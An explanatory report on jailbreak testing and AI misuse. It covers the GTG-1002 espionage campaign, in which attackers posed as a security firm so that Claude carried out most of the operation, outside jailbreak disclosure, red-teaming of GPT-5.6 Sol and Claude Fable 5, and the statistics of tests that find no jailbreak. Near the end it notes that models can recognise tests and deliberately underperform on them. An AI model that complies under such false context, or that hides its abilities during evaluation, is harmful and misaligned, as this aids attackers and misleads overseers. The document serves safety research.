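Developers also investigate suspicious users and publish some of their findings. These reports cover attackers whom traffic samples miss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated it and identified it as espionage, then disclosed the case in November.

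Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that the attackers made Claude treat them as a cybersecurity company carrying out defensive tests. Claude then performed 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

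Red-teamers had known for years that false context could jailbreak a model, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. The espionage case adds evidence that a serious attacker exploited this weakness in a commercial service, for a task far longer than the single questions in most benchmarks.

The attack also shows why developers need more than refusals, since the attackers had already got past Claude's safety training when Anthropic's monitoring detected them. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies. Anthropic also added classifiers to recognise similar misuse.

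The account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. More importantly, one detected campaign says nothing about how many others went undetected. The number of cases a developer finds is roughly

cases found = cases that occur × share detected

If a developer finds 20 misuse campaigns one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at detecting it. Developers are also more likely to detect conspicuous attackers. Someone who asks a few careful questions from several accounts is harder to find, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware sends the developer no traffic.

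Anthropic has continued to publish such reports. The malware catalogue Malpedia links to one from September 2026, *Countering misuse of AI*, in its entry for the 2025 case and tags it with 37 labels for groups of actors. Evidence from outside the companies is often second-hand. For example, AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. If true, this is important evidence of intent, but it does not measure how much the models helped.

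### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a model on the market needs to tell the developer without revealing it to criminals. In an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that the system for doing this is broken. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and could gain from a larger role for outside testers.

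They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see.

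Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 more openly, under a programme it set up after the US government suspended access to the model. The programme doesn't pay people for reports, but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products and argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of attack. SpaceXAI provides an email address, to which Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical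 weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

Testers also have legal worries. Companies that invite reports of ordinary security flaws often offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It may not protect someone who jailbreaks a model, because requesting harmful output breaks the developer's usage policy and many programmes exclude jailbreaks. Developers, in turn, worry that a written record of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to ignore reports, but they don't show that it caused any particular company's silence.

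Their proposal is modelled on conventional computer security. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of security flaws, arranged fixes with the affected companies and then published warnings. They want an independent body to do the same for jailbreaks, using a common scale of severity. Until that body exists, they ask developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms after the problem is fixed or a set waiting period ends. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center.

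The comparison with software is imperfect because a software patch can often close a particular flaw completely, while a developer may block one jailbreak and leave close variations working, as OpenAI apparently did in 2023. Publishing details after a fix could therefore help attackers. That is a good reason to keep prompts and harmful answers secret, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, but not to hide permanently that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to respond.

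### Successes and failures that nobody publishes

Suppose 20 teams each spend a week trying to jailbreak a model, and three succeed. If only those three publish, the public record contains three successes and no failures. If all 20 have signed confidentiality agreements, it may contain nothing. In either case, readers can't work out from the record that three in 20 teams succeeded.

Some publishing habits make models look easier to jailbreak than they are. Researchers, forum users and journalists are more likely to write about a working jailbreak than about a week of refusals. Reports also keep circulating after the developer has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model, and people still cite high success rates from 2023 as if they described current systems.

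Other factors make models look safer. Attackers keep useful jailbreaks to themselves, responsible researchers withhold dangerous ones, and bounty hunters may be required to keep theirs private. Developers like to announce that a model withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. They can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish.

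The two biases may not cancel out, and they can differ by subject. Anthropic lets researchers publish cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 but keeps reports about biological weapons confidential, so the public record could contain more cyber jailbreaks than biological ones even if the biological safeguards were weaker. Counting published jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare safeguards across subjects or across companies with different disclosure rules.

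Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed independent body to publish the number and severity of jailbreaks found in each model and the time taken to fix them. This would reveal much of what is now kept secret about successful jailbreaks. Readers would also need to know how many people tried and failed, and how long they spent, to estimate how hard a model is to break.

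## Two models tested in several ways: GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5

Few models have a public record detailed enough to compare different kinds of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both released in the summer of 2026, come closest. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing. Days after the launch, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on the released model and found none. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release found no universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

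### OpenAI's own tests

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI tested it with and without its surrounding safeguards, and without them it improved on GPT-5.5 in only some areas. On cybersecurity requests taken from real use, Sol replied safely 98.1% of the time, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the figure for the most serious biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, though Sol also refused fewer harmless biology questions. In a separate test, Sol resisted jailbreaks that probe and escalate over several turns about as well as GPT-5.5 did.

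Most of the added protection therefore had to come from the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. They also block some legitimate work, so ChatGPT and Codex users can retry a request on a less capable model.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks attacked the complete system, using optimisation, reinforcement learning and other methods. The search used as much computing as running one Nvidia A100 chip for 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI measured success by whether the model completed CyberGym tasks. This is a harder standard than getting one harmful answer, because the attack has to keep getting past the safeguards over hundreds of steps in which the model uses software tools. The best jailbreak's score fell from 10.0% to 0% after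 OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response.

The 0% figure is for one attack that OpenAI already knew about. A new search of the same size against the repaired system would better measure how hard it had become to break. OpenAI reports no such result, although it says it will keep searching after launch.

The four private red-teaming organisations began work on 3 June and combined human experts with automated tools. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI looked for attacks that produced prohibited answers to several examples, then tried them on longer tests. Many testers had worked on earlier OpenAI launches and knew how its safeguards behaved.

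OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It does not say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each took, so readers can't tell whether jailbreaks were harder to find in the last week than in the first.

### Every round at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute had similar grey-box access. Some of the universal cyber jailbreaks it found let the model work through long tasks as an agent, finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's skill on public tests of offensive hacking.

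The institute found jailbreaks in every round, and this is more informative than any one of them. In each later round, the testers faced a system that OpenAI had already improved in response to their previous findings. OpenAI was fixing particular jailbreaks, but there were still others to find. It would be a sign of progress if each round took longer than the last, but OpenAI gives neither the number of rounds nor the hours spent on each.

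The comparison with OpenAI's automated search also suggests that computing budget is a poor measure of red-teaming. The search's best attack completed a tenth of the tasks after 700,000 hours of computing, while the institute took only hours to find jailbreaks that supported long hacking tasks. The gap can't be measured exactly because OpenAI does not give a CyberGym score for the institute's jailbreaks.

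### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI tested jailbreaks closer to what an attacker could assemble from public material. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others disguise it, add a false context or follow up on the model's reply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

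The 360 harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each domain. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were simpler and more openly malicious. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. They tested those that worked on at least half of the eight on 24 more, and those that also passed this second stage on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

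| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. The expert's attacks worked best in domains where random search had already found weaknesses, so the expert's experience made the attacks stronger but did not reveal new kinds of failure.

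Newer models were not always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. None of the combinations was a universal jailbreak in any domain on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, the previous OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The researchers ran the first round on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. The automated judge's errors, however, may have made the two models look safer than they are. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass.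 Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, so the judge must miss fewer jailbreaks with some attacks, but the absence of biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In cybersecurity the judge missed only 11.4%, so an attack with a true success rate of about 85% would normally have passed.

FAR.AI claims in a subheading of its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 "did not fail once". That is true only of universal jailbreaks as FAR.AI defined them, so an attack that succeeded on 70% of the requests in a domain would not have counted as a failure.

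### What the prices mean

The table's prices for Grok and Gemini are the money spent attacking each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The 63 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 cost an average of $58 each, so the total was about $3,700.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten near-copies of the same trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes random combinations one at a time, drops those that do badly on eight requests, and tests the rest on about a hundred until one proves reliable:

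expected cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This calculation gives near-copies less weight, which raises the number of combinations the attacker is expected to try. The estimates run from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cybersecurity for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 in the same two domains for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest domain under the simple average, at $24, but here it was the most expensive of the four in which Grok failed, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled one another. Individual prices depend heavily on the method, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

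FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 or Fable 5, so it could only calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one. It is 95% confident that, if one exists among attacks of this type, someone searching the same way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The same bound applies to both models in every domain, and to Grok and Gemini in biology. The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched without success, so a longer failed search would have raised it, and it can't show which of the two models is better defended.

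All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The paper doesn't support that as a claim about universal jailbreaks, because it reports no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5, and most of the ones found by random search worked in only one domain.

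FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model that fails can be jailbroken with familiar techniques that competitors already block, so its developer has no good excuse. But a model can pass and still be vulnerable to attacks the test left out, including every method that revises its attack in response to the target. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, against which fixed attacks stop making progress. They left these methods out because running a separate search for each of so many attacks and requests would have taken too many resources.

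### Why the GPT-5.6 results differ

The institute and FAR.AI attacked the same model within weeks of each other, but their tests differed in almost every other respect.

| Field | AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Grey-box, with the safety reasoner's thoughts, the policy wording and live classifier labels | Black-box, through OpenAI's ordinary interface for developers |
| Attack | Adaptive | Static |
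| Criterion | A jailbreak that works across cyber requests, with no published percentage | At least 75% of 72 requests in a domain |
| Domain | Cybersecurity, in the results OpenAI reports | Cybersecurity and four kinds of weapon |
| Form of the task | Included long tasks with the model as an agent | Chat replies, some with a scripted follow-up |
| Safeguard version | Successive versions before launch | The released version |
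| Date | Up to the launch on 9 July, between fixes | The week of 13 July, after the fixes |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

The dates alone could explain the disagreement if OpenAI's last fixes had closed every gap. The institute didn't think they had, since it expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. The GPT-5.5 results also suggest that timing isn't the whole explanation. The institute broke that model's cyber safeguards in six hours that spring, and FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak in it. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but FAR.AI's test has now twice found no universal jailbreak in a model line that the institute's experts could break.

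A more likely explanation is that the institute's testers could adapt their attacks and see why the safeguards had flagged them. Nobody has published a test that separates these two advantages. Giving the same testers ordinary access to the released model would show how much of their speed came from the extra information.

The difference in criteria probably matters less. FAR.AI's 75% criterion is demanding, but so is supporting long hacking tasks, as the institute's jailbreaks did. OpenAI reports universal jailbreaks from the institute only in cybersecurity, which leaves a gap in the record for biology. The public evidence there consists of OpenAI's own figures, a brief account of the private firms' work and FAR.AI's result of zero, which came from the domain where its judge missed the most.

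FAR.AI's result is good evidence that someone who combines techniques from public forums will struggle to misuse GPT-5.6. It is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do in a few weeks. The institute's result is better evidence of that, even after allowing for the institute's privileged access. The $14,200 bound applies only to attackers who search at random with FAR.AI's toolkit, so it is consistent with jailbreaks that took hours.

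### Fable 5 from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train other models on its output. They sent flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic said before the launch that the US government, the AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

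Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". In a minor jailbreak, an attacker gets slightly past the classifiers, and the model does something within this margin that Anthropic had meant to block but doesn't consider dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

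Claims of jailbreaks came within days. One hacker claimed to have a working prompt, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with US officials. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

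On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked national security powers in a letter to Anthropic and barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

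### How dangerous was Amazon's finding?

According to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, the report persuaded officials that jailbreaks of this kind were imminent. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion.

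Amodei told officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had drawn out only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos.

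Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told reporters that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model what any defender would ask, and that the model is meant for such questions. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

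Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to measure uplift, but Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The same technique might still have worked on a harder target that only a Mythos-class model could break, which is what officials had reason to fear. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability to break such targets, but it was judging its own product while trying to get it back on sale.

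Other tests found further weaknesses in Fable 5 but did not settle how serious they were. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security group 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the first day and found that 11 worked. The group counted 130 on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The suspension cut its work on Fable 5 short, so the improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these counts. In the same month, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks that drew hundreds of harmful answers from the model. None of these tests produced a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one.

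On the published evidence, the Amazon finding gave attackers little or nothing they didn't already have. It did show that someone could get past the classifiers within days of launch. Officials who took this as a sign that more serious jailbreaks would follow were making a forecast that no public test result supports.

### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for the technique Amazon had reported, and says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. The company also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair summary, the government's specialists thought highly of the old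 safeguards, which its order had treated as inadequate.

The repair makes the classifier interrupt more harmless coding and debugging. It may also have improved security only a little, because the classifier passes the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

In a later post, which also contained a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic clarified that the classifiers should stop Fable 5 from writing exploits and from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic accepts Fable 5 finding vulnerabilities that those models can also find, though the safety margin still blocks many such requests. The boundary therefore depends on what competitors have released, so a request that Anthropic blocks this year could become acceptable next year without any change in Fable 5.

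FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the new classifier was in place, so its result of zero doesn't show how the June version would have done. The result also doesn't contradict Amazon's finding, because a technique that unlocked one borderline behaviour would work on far fewer than 75% of FAR.AI's cyber requests.

### Later models

OpenAI's models have since become much better at hacking. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute ran these tests without the public version's cyber safeguards. A jailbreak of Astra that preserved its abilities, as the jailbreaks of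 GPT-5.6 appeared to do, would now be far more useful to an attacker.

More capable models have not always been more resistant to jailbreaks. In the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks declined. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. Gray Swan has started a public tracker that covers later models from OpenAI and Anthropic. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figures for individual models on this point.

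## What a test that finds no jailbreak can prove

Anthropic and FAR.AI have both reported tests in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. One reproduced jailbreak proves that a model can be jailbroken, but a test in which no attack succeeds, called a null result, cannot prove that the model can't be. At best, it puts an upper limit on how often attacks of the kind tried would succeed. That limit depends on the number of attempts and on assumptions that may not hold.

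### The zero-event bound

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of the prompts from which a tester draws a sample. If the answers are independent, the chance that n prompts produce no harmful answer is

(1 − p)^n

To get a 95% upper bound on p after a clean test, the tester finds the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

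This approximation is called the rule of three. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher rate of harmful answers would give at least one in more than 95% of such tests.

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test could still give them often enough to matter. In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often models with various rates of harmful answers would give none in tests of different sizes.

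| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. A service using that model would give about 1,000 harmful answers a day if it received a million such prompts daily.

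None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations of techniques was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. By the same formula, this gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that would work. But the toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so if each was equally likely to be drawn, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks. Even then, an attacker searching at random would need more than 300 tries on average to find one.

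In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, none of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak. Counting each tester as one attempt gives an upper bound of 1.6% on a tester's chance of finding one. In the public challenge that followed, four of 339 participants, or 1.2%, got answers to all eight questions. The two tests differed in several ways, but that success rate is consistent with the bound from the first.

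The bound also requires the judge to detect every harmful answer. If it detects only a share s of them, the tester has to divide the bound by s. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers, which would raise the 0.57% bound to 0.75%.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how far to change an existing opinion about a model. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the model's rate of harmful answers is either p or half of p. The likelihood ratio for n clean answers is

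Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The new odds that the model has the higher rate are the old odds multiplied by Λ. With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so after a clean test, someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

If exactly one of the n answers is harmful, the ratio is instead

Λ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n−1)

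The table shows how much each result changes the odds for a test of 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 times, towards the lower rate | 6.8 times, towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7 times, towards the lower rate | 1.8 times, towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 times, towards the lower rate | 1.5 times, towards the higher rate |
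| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 times, towards the lower rate | 1.95 times, towards the higher rate |

For common harms, a clean result is therefore stronger evidence than a single failure. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. In the first two rows, one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. For rare harms, a clean result gives a developer almost no evidence about which rate is correct, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

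This comparison concerns two rates that are both above zero. One success nearly settles a different question, which is whether a model can give a particular harmful answer at all. If the chance of a false alarm is 1%, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that it can by 100, while a null result for a rare harm barely changes them. A company estimating how often its customers will see offensive replies needs to compare rates, but asking whether the model can fail at all is more useful for a universal jailbreak that someone could use again and again.

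The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less to approve release. That takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A developer who can run no more than 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. For such harms, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

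### What counts as one attempt

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent attempt. In practice, people who build test sets often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so the extra prompts add less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians use this correction:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 21, and the bound is about 13%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends that published bounds use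 a statistical model of the correlation.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes the same difficulty. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four in 328 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw such an answer. The share of answers that were harmful matters more to users, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic did not say how many of the five answers to each of those four prompts were harmful. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI companies and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for correlated answers.

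The unit changes again when a person attacks the model. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has made one attempt. For a second independent attempt, a different tester has to start again without knowing what the first one tried. If the expert fails, counting the messages separately gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, but the correct bound from one failed attempt is 95%, so the failure alone is almost no evidence of how often such attempts would succeed.

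One failed campaign can still be good evidence if the testers' record is known. Suppose a team jailbreaks 90% of badly defended models and 10% of well-defended ones. The likelihood ratio for a failure is

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to single prompts to match this. Failure by a team that also jailbreaks 85% of well-defended models is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.67. Both teams succeed equally often against weak models, so that success rate alone doesn't determine how much their failures show. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the calculation.

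To estimate the first percentage, testers need a positive control, a model known to be breakable that they attack under the same conditions. Without one, they can't tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because they lacked skill. FAR.AI had rough positive controls in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the same toolkit broke many times, though in biology the only control was the older Grok 4.3. These results show that the toolkit can break less well-defended models, but not that it would detect a subtle weakness in the best ones. A closer control would be a copy of the target with a weakness the developer planted without telling the testers.

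The second percentage is harder to estimate because doing so requires models known to be safe enough. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it is unclear which models could be used.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that the zero-event bound has been in the medical literature since 1983. The harm rates in the examples are assumptions because few companies publish measured ones. An adaptive method that found rare failures much faster than random prompts do would also change what an affordable test can establish. The formulas are sound, but developers need to get the failure rates they put into them from another source.

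### Attacks that the test did not include

A larger sample doesn't help if attackers use a kind of prompt that the test left out. Suppose a model always complies with one unusual type of request, which makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts the tester samples from. The model will pass a 520-prompt test 95% of the time, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will send only that type of request and succeed every time. If the tester's pool contains no requests of that type, the model could give a billion clean answers in testing and still comply with every such attack.

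To apply a null result to real attacks, a developer has to assume some connection between those attacks and the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages, mainly from ordinary use, in a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. This is little help in judging a jailbreak test, because a test of attacks ought to look different from ordinary use. Kaur accepts this and says that a comparison with real attacks would need a large public collection of them, which doesn't seem to exist. Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks from online communities is only a partial substitute.

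Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the probability that small open models would give a harmful answer to each version. For one request about spreading prejudice, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with a rewording. A benchmark with only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a refusal. Attackers who adapt to a model's replies search for such rewordings deliberately, which is how they beat defences that had passed static tests.

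### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 recognised almost all the traditional evaluations. This doesn't prove that it changed its answers, but Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately do worse on evaluations. A model could hide a willingness to help with harmful requests in the same way.

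A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from a null result. A badly defended model might, for example, have a 30% chance of recognising the whole test and refusing everything in it. It would then pass at least 30% of the time, however many prompts the tester uses, because the answers all depend on whether the model recognised the test. If a safe model always passes, a clean result is at least 0.3 times as likely from the badly defended model as from the safe one. Someone who started with even odds between the two could not bring the probability that the model is badly defended below 23%.

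Positive controls don't solve the problem of models recognising tests. If the target recognises tests and the control model doesn't, success against the control exaggerates how well the test works on the target. Recognising a test could also make a model more likely to answer a harmful request, if it judges the situation isn't real.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Counting only whether each answer was harmful leaves out the hidden probabilities that Kapoor and colleagues measured. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that a small test had not produced.

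They call the chance that one sampled answer to a prompt shows the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test and keep the ten highest values. These usually follow a pattern that can be extended to larger numbers of prompts:

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−b)

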